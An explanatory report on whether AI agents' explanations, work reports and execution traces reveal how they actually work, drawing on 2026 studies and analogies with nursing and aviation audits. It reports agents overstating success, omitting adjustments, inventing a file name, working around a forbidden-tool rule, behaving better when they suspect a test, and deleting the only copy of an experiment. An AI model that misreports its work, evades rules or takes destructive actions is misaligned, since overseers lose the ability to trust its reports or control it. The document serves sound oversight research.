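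Even where the text affects the answer, a reader may not see which part does. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured the importance of each step by restarting a small model from that point 50 times and counting how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks look equally useful, but the first did not change the chance of the final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. Fewer than 2% of steps on the main test set made a substantial difference. Other models did poorly at identifying these steps from the text, especially when the answer was correct.

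On some tasks, a model's answer is settled before it writes any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple statistical tool could read the final answer from the model's internal state at that stage.

These experiments used small models on test questions, and the results may differ for agents at work. But they suggest that an agent's reasoning text is least likely to have guided its actions on tasks it finds easy, and normal work consists mostly of such tasks. Ericsson and Simon described something similar in people's reports of well-practised tasks. Reasoning text may therefore be more useful for learning how an agent dealt with an unusual night than how it gets through an ordinary one.

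### Explanations that predict behaviour

The best case for self-explanations comes from testing whether they are useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. A hospital could apply the same test to the nurse's story about the ampoules.

The researchers gave a model a short description, for example of a patient, and asked whether the patient had heart disease and why. They then took a second real patient from the same data who differed in at most two characteristics, such as age and cholesterol. Another model, the predictor, guessed what the first model would say about the second patient, once after seeing only its answer about the first and once after seeing its explanation too.

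Suppose that the predictor is right in 70 of 100 cases without the explanations and in 79 with them. The explanations have corrected 9 of 30 possible errors, which makes the score 30%. The general formula is:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A score of 100% would mean that the explanations make prediction perfect, 0% that they don't improve it, and a negative score that they make it worse. Dividing by the largest possible improvement makes scores comparable between models that are easy to predict and models that are hard to predict.

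The test covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income, employees leaving their jobs and moral dilemmas. Five predictors made the guesses. Every model's explanations helped, with scores between 11% and 37%, and accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. Reasoning text used in place of the explanations led to the same conclusion.

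How much explanations helped varied widely, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. Models do not always give the same answer to the same question, which no explanation could fix, but this accounts for only part of the shortfall. For one model, a perfect predictor would have scored 78%, but the real explanations achieved 36%.

The explanations were also sometimes worse than none. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. The smallest models had the highest rates, and the larger ones were mostly between 6% and 9%. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it followed the principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men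 and the women, it swerved, so the four men died in both versions. The stated principle sounded sensible, like the reasons people gave for choosing a photograph they had not chosen, and only the second case showed that GPT-5.2 did not consistently follow it.

These are single yes-or-no judgments about short descriptions, while an agent's work consists of long chains of actions. Mayne and colleagues also note that their measure is an average and that the models they tested had no obvious incentive to mislead.

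### Whether the model knows more than an onlooker

An explanation might help a predictor just because it is sensible, whoever wrote it. Nisbett and Wilson had the same worry about people's explanations of themselves, and compared their participants with outsiders. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, and repeated the test.

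| Family explaining itself | Score with its own explanations | Score with an outside model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Each family's own explanations were better than an outside model's, even when the outside model was stronger. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Part of the advantage may come from access to their own reasoning text, but the Gemma models write none and still had a small advantage. However, the outside explanations achieved roughly nine tenths of the score, which suggests that the engineer could get most of the benefit of the agent's explanation from a different model that had reached the same decision.

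Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no advantage for models predicting themselves. They trained each of two small models to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter its own behaviour, and whether it would alter the other's. A model with privileged knowledge should have predicted itself better than the other model could after the same training, but the two did equally well. In another test, a much larger Qwen model had to explain what had led to its answer, which a planted hint may or may not have influenced. It was right about the hint 59% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8, working only from the transcript, was right 64% of the time. The experiments differ too much for one to refute the other, but together they suggest that any privileged knowledge is small.

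Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper from July, that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer. They say it generates the explanation in the same way as the answer, without information about how it reached that answer. They add that asking for an explanation can change the decision, and that models tend to tell people what they want to hear. They also doubt most tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the model's actual process, since a model's answers vary from run to run and can change when someone removes a comma.

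Mayne and colleagues partly avoid these objections to testing by using real cases instead of artificial edits and estimating the effect of run-to-run variation. Whether models have access to their own internal states is harder to settle and is a question for interpretability research, but the positive results may not depend on the answer. A model that gives great weight to age when it judges patients may do the same when it writes about them, without examining itself. Its explanation would then predict its judgments, much as a person's opinions about nursing predict some of what she does on a ward.

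Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating a self-explanation as an argument to evaluate, not as a report of what happened. That seems right for the engineer too, as long as the evaluation includes a test. People often find these explanations persuasive even when the answer is wrong.

### The nurse's account and the agent's

Neither the nurse nor the agent can reliably identify causes, so it would be unfair to hold the agent to a standard she does not meet. The four questions show that their accounts have different weaknesses.

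An agent's reasoning text exists before the action and may have contributed to it, so it is more likely to share a source with the action than an explanation given afterwards, such as the nurse's the next morning or the agent's own on request. The nurse's best evidence was that she had five ampoules in her hand, which an outsider would not have known. An agent's trace usually contains facts of this kind already, and another model can read them there. That leaves mainly the cause to ask the agent about, and people report causes least accurately of all, though models may be no better.

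The agent's explanation is most useful for predicting what the agent would do in other cases, since Mayne and colleagues have shown that such explanations carry real information. They did not test people, so their result doesn't show whether a nurse would score higher. In practice, the engineer can test the agent's explanation sooner than a nurse's. If the agent says that it used the old password because the instruction was urgent, the engineer can remove the urgent wording and see whether the agent asks for a new password instead.

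Both accounts also need to be checked against a record that their author did not write. For the nurse this was the count in the medicine cupboard, and for the agent it is the program's record of which file it opened and which password it sent. Neither record shows why the nurse or the agent acted that way. Leading questions can distort both accounts, but the risk is probably greater with a model that tends to agree with the person asking. Such a model will answer "yes" to "Did you use the old password because the job was urgent?", and that answer is very weak evidence of the reason.

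The largest gap may be in the conditions nobody thought to ask about. The nurse mentioned in passing that the screen showed the dose as "5.0". A model can also mention such things unprompted, but the hint tests show how often it leaves out information that changed its answer, particularly when that information came through a tool. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that invented a file name when it had to call a tool and the real file was missing. The developer's standing instructions required it to respond with "NO other text", and without that rule the model pointed out that the file was missing. This looks much like the nurse's conflict between two regulations, and it is exactly what a study of normal work is meant to find. The researchers found it by editing the instructions and rerunning the model, not by asking it.

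## What an agent's report of its work leaves out

When the backup agent finished, it wrote "Backup repaired". This self-report is a different kind of evidence from the explanation the engineer got by asking about the old password. An explanation gives causes, which the trace does not record, so researchers can only test it indirectly. A self-report mostly states what the agent did and what resulted, so the engineer can compare much of it with the trace line by line. The comparison can reveal claims about things that never happened and events that the report omits.

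### Plan, log and report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, made this comparison for 5,851 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls and come from a public collection that *SWE-chat* (2026) introduced. Open-source developers contribute to the collection by installing a tool that logs their sessions.

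The researchers looked for three records in each session. The plan is what the agent wrote it would do, in prose or in a task list. The log is the sequence of tool calls in the trace, and the report is the agent's own account of what it did. To make the records comparable, they reduced each to a sequence of action types. READ means opening or searching files, WRITE means creating or changing them, EXECUTE means running commands or tests, and NETWORK means fetching something from elsewhere. Two other types cover task management and everything else. A language model picked out the steps in the plans and the claims in the reports.

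Suppose the engineer asks an agent to send the nightly backup to a new storage service. The agent writes that it will read the settings, change the address and run a test backup. It reads the settings file and the backup script, and changes the address. Then it finds the old address in a second settings file and changes it there too. It fetches the new service's status page, which shows no problems, instead of running a test backup. It reports, "I read the settings, changed the address and ran a test backup."

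| Record | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Plan | READ, WRITE, EXECUTE |
| Log | READ, READ, WRITE, READ, WRITE, NETWORK |
| Report | READ, WRITE, EXECUTE |

The study's measures rely partly on the longest common subsequence (LCS) of two records, which is the longest series of steps that occurs in both in the same order, even if other steps come in between. The LCS of the plan and the log is READ, WRITE, which has a length of 2.

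| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ planned steps | 1 − 2/3 = 0.33 |
| Omission | 1 − log entries that a claim matches ÷ all log entries | 1 − 2/6 = 0.67 |
| Recoverability | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.44 |
| Repair | LCS(report, plan) ÷ claims − LCS(report, log) ÷ claims | 3/3 − 2/3 = 0.33 |

Divergence is 0 if the log contains every planned step in the planned order, and 1 if it contains none of them. Omission is the share of log entries that the report does not refer to, where each claim in the report can match only one entry.

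To measure recoverability, a model that sees only the report lists the actions the report implies. In the example, the model would list READ, WRITE and EXECUTE. Two of the three are in the log, so precision is 2/3. Those two account for two of the log's six entries, so recall is 1/3.

Repair is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log. Here it is positive because the agent planned and reported a test backup but never ran it.

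### What the study found

On average, a report referred to about 9% of the agent's actions (an omission score of 0.906). Average recoverability was 0.20. Agents abandoned about 28% of the steps they had planned. *From Plan to Action* (2026) found that programming agents also vary in how closely they follow plans that people give them.

Divergence did not predict whether a developer would later change or delete lines the agent had written. The odds ratio was 1.00, where 1 means no relationship, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 1.35. This fits Safety-II, which treats departures from the plan as an ordinary part of successful work. The support is weak because later changes are only a rough sign of trouble. Developers also rewrite code that works and leave unnoticed faults in place.

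Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that omission was about 1.6 percentage points higher in the sessions that developers later corrected. This contradicts their abstract, which says that omission did not depend on later correction either. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too small to help an engineer decide which reports to distrust.

The median repair score was 0, and 39% of scores were positive, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the further the work diverged from the plan, the more the report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log, with a correlation of 0.55 between divergence and repair. The median score was negative in sessions that followed the plan exactly and positive in those that diverged most.

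Part of this trend results from how the measures are defined. If the log contains every planned step in order, then whatever the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, so repair cannot rise above 0. The more planned steps are missing from the log, the higher repair can go. Controlling for the lengths of the three records, as the researchers did, does not remove this limit. Pairing each plan and log with the report from some other session would show how much of the trend is an artefact. Until someone does that, the drift towards the plan is plausible but uncertain.

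The action types are also coarse, so divergence stays at 0 if an agent plans to read one file and reads a different one. The analysis of divergence and repair excludes sessions without a recognizable plan. All the sessions are about coding, and 83% of them used a single agent program, Claude Code, so the figures may not hold for agents that do other work.

### Claims that the log does not support

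Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count false claims, but this part of the study failed. Simple rules matched some claims to the log, such as those that named a file, and a language model judged most of the others. When the researchers checked 99 of the model's judgments by hand, they found support in the log for 36% of the claims, while the model had found it for 67%. Agreement was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). One agent had claimed "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's count of unsupported claims. They argue that the omission figure still holds, because a lenient judge can only add matches between claims and actions, which makes omission look smaller than it is.

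Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, manually reviewed 435 reports from the same collection. One researcher compared each report with the record of the work that preceded it, and another checked the result. In 37% of the reports, they found at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support.

In one analysis of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved, often on the basis of real work. In one case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but it had tested the previous version, which was still running. Such a claim is hard to catch because the log contains a successful check.

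Agents' reports of failure seem more trustworthy than their reports of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tested agents on building other agents, the record contradicted nine of the final reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. It contradicted none of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion. These numbers are small, but *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) points the same way. Its agents had to read a set of files, and they left at least one required file unread in 68% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended with a report that claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. This is a problem for studying normal work, because most of it ends with a claim of success.

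### Plans and situated action

Long before language models, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman developed the idea that accounts written afterwards make work look more planned than it was. She was studying people who struggled with a photocopier and its computerized help system at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. The system's designers had assumed that people act by carrying out plans.

Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985) opens with two ways of crossing the open sea, taken from earlier anthropologists. A European navigator charts a course and steers to stay on it. A navigator from the Pacific islands of Truk starts with a destination and responds to the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of the water against the boat. He can point to his destination at any moment, but he cannot describe his course.

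Suchman argues that all purposeful action, including the European navigator's, is essentially like the Trukese navigator's. She calls it situated action, because people work out what to do from the circumstances they meet. In her view, people use plans to think and talk about action, but plans do not determine it. Plans have to be vague, since nobody can foresee the circumstances. Afterwards, people can always describe their actions as if they had followed a rational plan, but the description leaves out the improvisation.

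Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, Ericsson's co-author, disagreed with Suchman in 1993, arguing that plans do control action and that departures from them are exceptions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think their results fit Suchman's view better, because agents routinely abandoned planned steps and then described their work as closer to the plan than it was.

A theory about people is hard to test on agents, though, because an agent's written plan usually stays in the text the model works from, so it may shape both the work and the report more directly than a person's plan would. The drift may also occur simply because a plan is already a short, orderly description of the job, which a model can easily reuse as a summary. The researchers mention this possibility but say they cannot confirm it or rule it out with their data.

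Whatever the cause, a report that drifts back to the plan omits the adjustments that Safety-II looks for. In the storage example, the agent changed the address in a second settings file that was not in the plan. Without this change, the backup might have kept going to the old service, so the next person to move the backup needs to know about that file. The agent also checked a status page instead of running the test backup, so nobody knows yet whether the new arrangement works. The report mentions neither adjustment. An engineer who reads it will conclude that the plan was adequate and that the agent followed it, because the report presents work-as-imagined as work-as-done. The engineer could correct this impression by reading the log and recognizing which lines mattered.

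### Whether a useful summary has to omit most actions

Any useful summary leaves out most of what happened. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a report of every action would be as long as the log. Their measure also exaggerates the problem because it matches each claim to only one action, even a claim such as "I changed the address in all twelve files." Four claims can cover at most 4 of 59 actions, so omission cannot fall below 0.93. The figure of one in eleven therefore mostly reflects how short the reports are.

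Suchman's own argument partly supports the reply. Suchman compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can also look at the terrain. Similarly, a short report does no harm if the engineer also follows the work. Its omissions become a problem when the engineer has only the report, and engineers often use agents so that they don't have to follow the work.

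A better test is whether the report conveys the facts a reader would need. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which agents were asked to fix 37 known bugs in open-source software. The agents had to investigate, make the fix, run tests and assess the remaining risk, reporting at each stage. A model then wrote questions about the state of the work, such as what had failed or what the agent had decided. The same model answered the questions twice, once from the reports and once from the full record. Over 4,799 questions, it scored 52.0% with the reports and 92.7% with the full record.

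The gap was 35 percentage points at the end of the 30 tasks in which the fix passed independent tests, so it was not limited to failed work. Models wrote the questions and graded the answers, and they may have favoured details that no supervisor needs, but the gap was 36 points among questions that two models both judged relevant to a supervisor's decisions. In one task on Django, a framework for building websites, the agent found that in certain configurations a user who changed their password and then opened the site on another device could get a server error instead of being logged out. A supervisor could not have learned this from the agent's progress reports.

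The reports often mentioned the relevant event without enough detail. For example, a report might mention that the agent ran a test but not what the test covered. Two people examined a sample of the missing information and put more than half of it in this category.

Better writing helps somewhat. When a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same total length, readers' scores rose by about 8 points, so brevity explains only part of the gap.

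The agents could supply the missing facts when asked. *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed* (Shorrock, 2020) lists lack of knowledge, difficulty in communicating it and fear of the consequences among the reasons why people's accounts differ from the work they describe. Lack of knowledge was hardly the obstacle for these agents, which answered 93.6% of the researchers' direct questions correctly. Interviewing an agent about what it did therefore works much better than interviewing it about why. But the agent scored only about one point higher than another reader with the same record, so the interview adds little to the record. An interview also depends on someone thinking of the right question, and an engineer who has never heard of the second settings file will not ask about it.

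Asking every agent in advance to report certain information may work better than questioning it afterwards. Xu and colleagues added summaries to the agents' reports and tested readers on facts they could not otherwise infer. Readers recovered 3% of these facts with an ordinary summary and 60% with one that had to cover the kinds of information that reports usually lacked, though the second summary was more than three times as long. When the targeted summary was about as long as the ordinary one, readers recovered 11%. The engineer could apply the same idea to adjustments by asking every agent to list the planned steps it skipped and the unplanned steps it took. The list might be wrong or incomplete, but each item would point the engineer to a particular place in the log.

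## Whether execution traces can replace watching the work

Engineers can identify skipped and added steps only if there is a record of the work. For an agent there usually is, because the surrounding program writes a trace while the agent works. To get a similar record of a nurse's work, a hospital would need an observer to follow her on every shift and note everything she touched, to the second. No hospital could afford that, but tracing an agent takes only a software setting. Traces record actions more completely than any observer could, but they contain much less about what the agent overlooked and what was happening around it, and few people read them closely.

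### What a trace holds

The closest thing to a common format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets standards for recording what software does. Its conventions for generative AI divide a run into spans, each recording one operation with its start and end. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines one type of span for invoking an agent and another for executing a tool, and each call to the model has its own span. The table lists the main fields, with invented values for the run that repaired the backup.

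| Field | Purpose | Backup run |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation identifier | Links all the spans of one run | 0412 |
| Agent name | Distinguishes agents that work together | night-ops |
| Operation | Type of step | Execute tool |
| Provider and model | Which model the program requested and which one answered | Same model for both |
| Start, end, error | Timing and technical failure | 02:10:04 to 02:10:05, no error |
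| Token counts | Amount of text the model read and wrote, including reasoning | 41,200 read, 310 written |
| Tool name and call identifier | Which tool ran | Run command |
| Instructions and messages* | Text that the model received and wrote | "Find out why the nightly backup fails and fix it" |
| Tool arguments and results* | What the tool received and returned | The search command and the lines it found |

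Software that follows the conventions should leave out the starred fields unless its operator asks for them, because their contents can be very long and may include private data. In this run, the arguments would contain the old password. Without them, the engineer would learn only that the agent ran a few commands and that none failed. A run in which the agent had properly obtained a new password could leave the same record. Honeycomb, which sells software for analysing such records, requires only the conversation identifier, the agent's name and the type of operation on an agent's spans. Whether a trace can replace an observer therefore depends first on a setting that somebody may have chosen to save money or protect privacy.

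Some providers return only a summary of the model's reasoning text, or none of it. The trace may then include the length of the reasoning but not its content.

The trace format is still changing. OpenTelemetry marks the conventions as in development, and its official list of fields, *Gen AI*, now points to a separate repository. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, 1.38 added details of tool calls, and 1.41 added the count of reasoning tokens. A firm that compares this year's runs with last year's has to check that any difference isn't due to a change in how the runs were recorded.

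Even an incomplete log can capture an adjustment clearly. *GH-AWTrace* (2026) collects logs of agents that run on the code-hosting site GitHub. In the cases it presents, the logs contain the agent's visible messages, its tool calls and the responses, but not the full prompt. One agent had to publish a summary of a user-reported problem. The program refused the agent's command because a rule forbade one of the tools the command used. The agent wrote that it would try a different approach, and then reported that it had published the summary. An observer on a ward would rarely see a workaround this clearly. But the excerpt does not show who wrote the rule, or whether they would have objected to the workaround.

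### What a trace leaves out

An execution trace has no entry for an option that the agent never considered. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. One task was to work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Local residents pay less, but the website shows their price only to visitors who tick a box, and the agent consistently assumed that the family was not local. For a children's museum in the same city, which lists all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the family was local. Only two of the 12 participants noticed the assumption about the aquarium, one because the program asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

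The trace includes options that the agent tried and dropped, but *Atlas* (2026) points out that a reader may have to search the middle of a long log for them, because the finished product contains no sign of them.

A cue that the agent ignored may still appear in full in the trace, which creates a different problem. Suppose the file with the old password also contains the comment "payroll only". If the trace includes tool results, the engineer can read the comment but cannot tell whether the agent disregarded it or considered it without saying so. The hint tests showed that models often don't mention cues that changed their answers. Running the work again without the comment could help show whether it affected what the agent did.

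People also do work that never passes through the agent's tools. Before going home, the engineer might have told a colleague that she would renew the password in the morning. The agent's repair would then look sensible in the trace, but anyone who had heard the conversation would know it was unnecessary. Even work done inside the tools can be hard to follow in the records. *Making Software Meaningful* (Meng, Namazov and colleagues, 2026) notes that analysts often find no simple match between the events in a log and users' actions, so they need elaborate queries to reconstruct what happened.

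Traces also leave out the state of the organization. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, one of whom said that another team had set up the agent and had probably chosen the model. A trace includes the model's name, but not who chose it, what they were trying to save, or whether anyone on duty could have issued a new password at two in the morning. An organization could add some of this to the trace, such as the duty roster, but somebody has to know beforehand which conditions matter. Nobody had thought to ask about the "5.0" on the nurse's screen.

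### What the law requires firms to log

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. An agent that repairs backups would usually fall outside the rule.

The recorded events must make it possible to identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by the system's supplier and the organization that uses it. The article lists specific items to log only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. These systems must log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. Prompts, tool calls and reasoning text do not appear in the article. Other provisions require suppliers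 and users to keep the logs for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported that July that an amending law had moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Even once the duties apply, a firm could comply by recording risky events and keep little about how the work ordinarily succeeds.

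### Flight recorders and observers in the cockpit

Airlines have decades of experience with both recording and watching. In flight data monitoring, an airline collects recordings of speed, height, engine power and many other values from every flight, and software picks out the flights that crossed a set limit. International rules require airlines that fly large aircraft to do this.

Monitoring can show, for example, how often crews make an unstable approach, in which the plane is close to the ground but too fast, too high or not yet ready to land. Crews are supposed to break off such an approach and try again. Flight Safety Foundation figures suggest that about 3% to 4% of approaches are unstable, and that crews land anyway in about 97% of them. Recorded data cannot show why they continue, so the foundation commissioned a survey of more than 2,000 pilots.

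The Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) puts a trained observer in the spare cockpit seat on ordinary flights. Robert Helmreich's group at the University of Texas developed it with airlines in the 1990s. The observer records threats (such as a storm or a late runway change), crew errors, and how the crew handled them. Crews may refuse an observer, the reports carry no names, and the airline promises not to punish anyone for what the observer sees.

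Helmreich reported in 2000 that more than half of the errors his observers recorded were deliberate departures from the rules, and that only about 2% of those had any consequence for the flight. Errors caused by a lack of skill were rare, but most of them had consequences. Continental Airlines ran an audit in 1996 and then trained its crews to catch errors. When it repeated the audit in 2000, it found better use of checklists and fewer unstable approaches. There was no comparison airline, so the improvement does not prove that the training worked.

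Airlines keep both methods because each finds problems the other misses. Suppose a captain sets the wrong altitude, and the first officer notices and has it corrected before the plane climbs. The flight crosses no limit, so the monitoring software flags nothing. An observer would record the error, who caught it, and the habit of cross-checking that made this possible. But observers cover a tiny fraction of flights and might never board one of the dozen that came in too fast on the same runway in a month. The software would find all twelve, and the airline could then ask the airport why controllers keep planes high for so long.

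An agent's trace can contain more than flight data because it can include messages as well as actions. Airlines have cockpit voice recordings, but these are mainly for accident investigators. Still, a trace reader depends on what the agent wrote, while an observer in the cockpit can also see a pilot glance at an instrument or hesitate.

### What recording has over watching

The strongest argument for traces is that they can cover every run. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) analysed 143,209 complete runs by 125 combinations of model and software. Watching them all, at an hour each, would take one person about 70 years of full-time work. Coverage matters most for rare adjustments. If an agent uses an old password in one run out of 500, someone who watches 100 runs has an 82% chance of never seeing it. The study also illustrates a drawback of such scale,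 since it did not examine the reasoning text and drew conclusions only about the visible steps.

Traces also record exact timing. An engineer can see that an agent tried a login four times in two seconds, which no observer would catch. The timing is harder to interpret, though. A nurse who pauses for 40 seconds at the bedside may be in doubt, but a tool call that takes 40 seconds may just be waiting on a slow server.

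Recording also mostly avoids the problem that people behave differently when watched. LOSA promises confidentiality to reduce this effect, but a stranger still sits in the cockpit. Tracing software normally adds nothing to the text the model reads, so turning it on does not change what the model does. However, developers who know their use of the agent is being logged, like those in the SWE-chat collection, may work more carefully than usual.

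However, a model can react to signs that its task is a test. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues had models distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The same year, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that models misbehaved less when they took their task to be a test.

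An agent may behave better when it thinks it is being tested, which weakens the argument for traces from staged work. If the engineer sets up a fake expired password to see what the agent does, the agent may ask for a new one because the situation looks staged. Traces of real jobs are much less affected. The agent may sometimes mistake a real job for a test and behave better than usual, but the trace still records how it did that job, even though it may do the next one differently. LOSA has the same difficulty with crews on their best behaviour, except that its observers know which flights they were on.

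### How people read traces

Execution traces are of little use if nobody reads them. Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed never made a point of looking at an agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who did look mostly skimmed. They gave agents small jobs that finished quickly, and they suspected a problem when they saw signs such as an unusually long run. Afterwards they reviewed the code, some of them line by line, but several treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of how it had worked. This is risky because agents often abandon planned steps. The interviews date from mid-2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer.

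Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four engineers use a coding agent to write a short script. Most read the plan carefully. Once the agent started working, two looked around the room, and a third made the remark that became the paper's title. Afterwards, none of the four could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could explain what the first one did. Four people are too few to generalize from, and an engineer can use a script safely without counting its functions. But these engineers paid least attention to the part of the run in which adjustments happen.

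Volume is part of the reason. In a survey of about 200 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write. Reviewers would have to read the trace in addition to that code.

Even with better displays of an agent's work, people can miss many of its errors. In one study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people judged whether an agent's answers were correct from summaries of its work, which came in three designs. When the answer was wrong, they caught it 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The designs were used with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. They had checked whether the agent took the steps they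 expected, but the mistake was in how it carried out one of them.

The researchers then built an interface around the list and tested it against the original display with 12 new people. Participants found errors faster with the new interface, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. Their overall accuracy hardly changed (77% against 73%), but they were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer (4.8 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale). *From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports a better result. Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about ten recorded coding sessions, and they did so more effectively and quickly with a visual display than with the ordinary logs. The two results may differ because a multiple-choice question tells people what to look for.

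*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) supports this explanation. The researchers planted a defect in the work and observed how people supervised the agent. Many participants read code, ran tests and sent follow-up requests but never examined the assumption that was wrong. The effective supervisors worked out what could fail, obtained evidence that would expose the failure, and interpreted that evidence correctly.

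The participants in these studies were checking a task they wanted finished, mostly under time pressure. A researcher of normal work can read a few dozen traces afterwards with a question such as "How do our agents get past missing permissions?" Cockpit observers are also trained and use a form that lists what to record. The studies therefore probably underestimate what trained readers could learn from traces, though none of them tested such readers.

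### Tools that label and summarize traces

Software can do part of the reading. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a vocabulary of 10 kinds of action, such as planning, executing and reflecting, with 46 subcategories and 120 finer ones. A language model applies these labels to passages in a trace and quotes the words that justify each label. In one run, an agent fixing a fault in Django concluded that its changes had been applied, said it would be wise to test them, noted that it could not run a server, and submitted the fix anyway. Each step is unremarkable on its own, but the labels made the sequence easy to spot and to search for in other runs. The same pattern appeared in 4 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 16 successful ones.

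To check the vocabulary, two of the researchers separately labelled 20 new sentences. Their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.87 for the 10 broad kinds and 0.72 for the subcategories. A model agreed with one of them at 0.74 and 0.71. But the sentences came from research papers about agents, which are tidier than traces. The researchers consider the tool good enough to compare broad profiles, but say that finer interpretation and diagnosis need more validation. They built the vocabulary from what other researchers had written about agents, so the tool is best at finding behaviour that somebody has already described. It can propose new subcategories, but an unfamiliar adjustment may still end up under "executing" along with everything else.

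*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that splits the user's request into separate requirements. For each step of the run, the program records whether the agent acted as if a requirement was settled, and whether the trace contains evidence that it was. If the backup agent had reported success without checking that a new backup file existed, the program would label the requirement "ungrounded". Such labels could be useful for studying normal work because they can identify skipped checks in runs that ended well.

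The researchers validated the program on 32 traces of agents answering questions with tools such as web search. A person wrote the step-by-step report for each trace by hand, and the program's reports matched 82% of the entries. A model asked to fill in the same form directly matched 6%. The test was strict, since any discrepancy in an entry counted as an error, and the researchers used their own form. All the automatic versions ran on a small Google model, so a stronger one might do better without the program.

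Plain summaries did badly too. When the model simply read a trace and described it, people judged 46% of its descriptions unfaithful to the trace. A second model acting as judge missed much of this, giving 83% of the descriptions a favourable overall rating, while people did so for 22%. An organization that has one model summarize its traces and another approve the summaries could therefore be misinformed without realizing it. Vineis and colleagues also stress that their program can explain only what the trace contains, so it cannot recover the aquarium's unticked box or the conversation about the password.

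For agents, the airlines' combination would mean having software check every trace and trained people read a random sample, including runs in which the software flagged nothing. The engineer could easily write a rule that flags any password taken from a file the instruction did not mention, but nobody would think to write it until someone had read an ordinary, successful run and noticed where the password came from.

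## What successful runs show

An engineer who reads an ordinary successful run can wrongly assume that a good result means the agent worked well, or look for a reason behind something that happened by chance. Researchers have compared thousands of successful and failed runs, and their results help avoid both mistakes, although nearly all the runs come from tests rather than real jobs.

### A good outcome and work done well

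*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was building a software project when the disk filled up. The agent deleted the largest directory it could find and carried on, and the automatic grader marked the task as solved. The directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so weeks of computation were lost.

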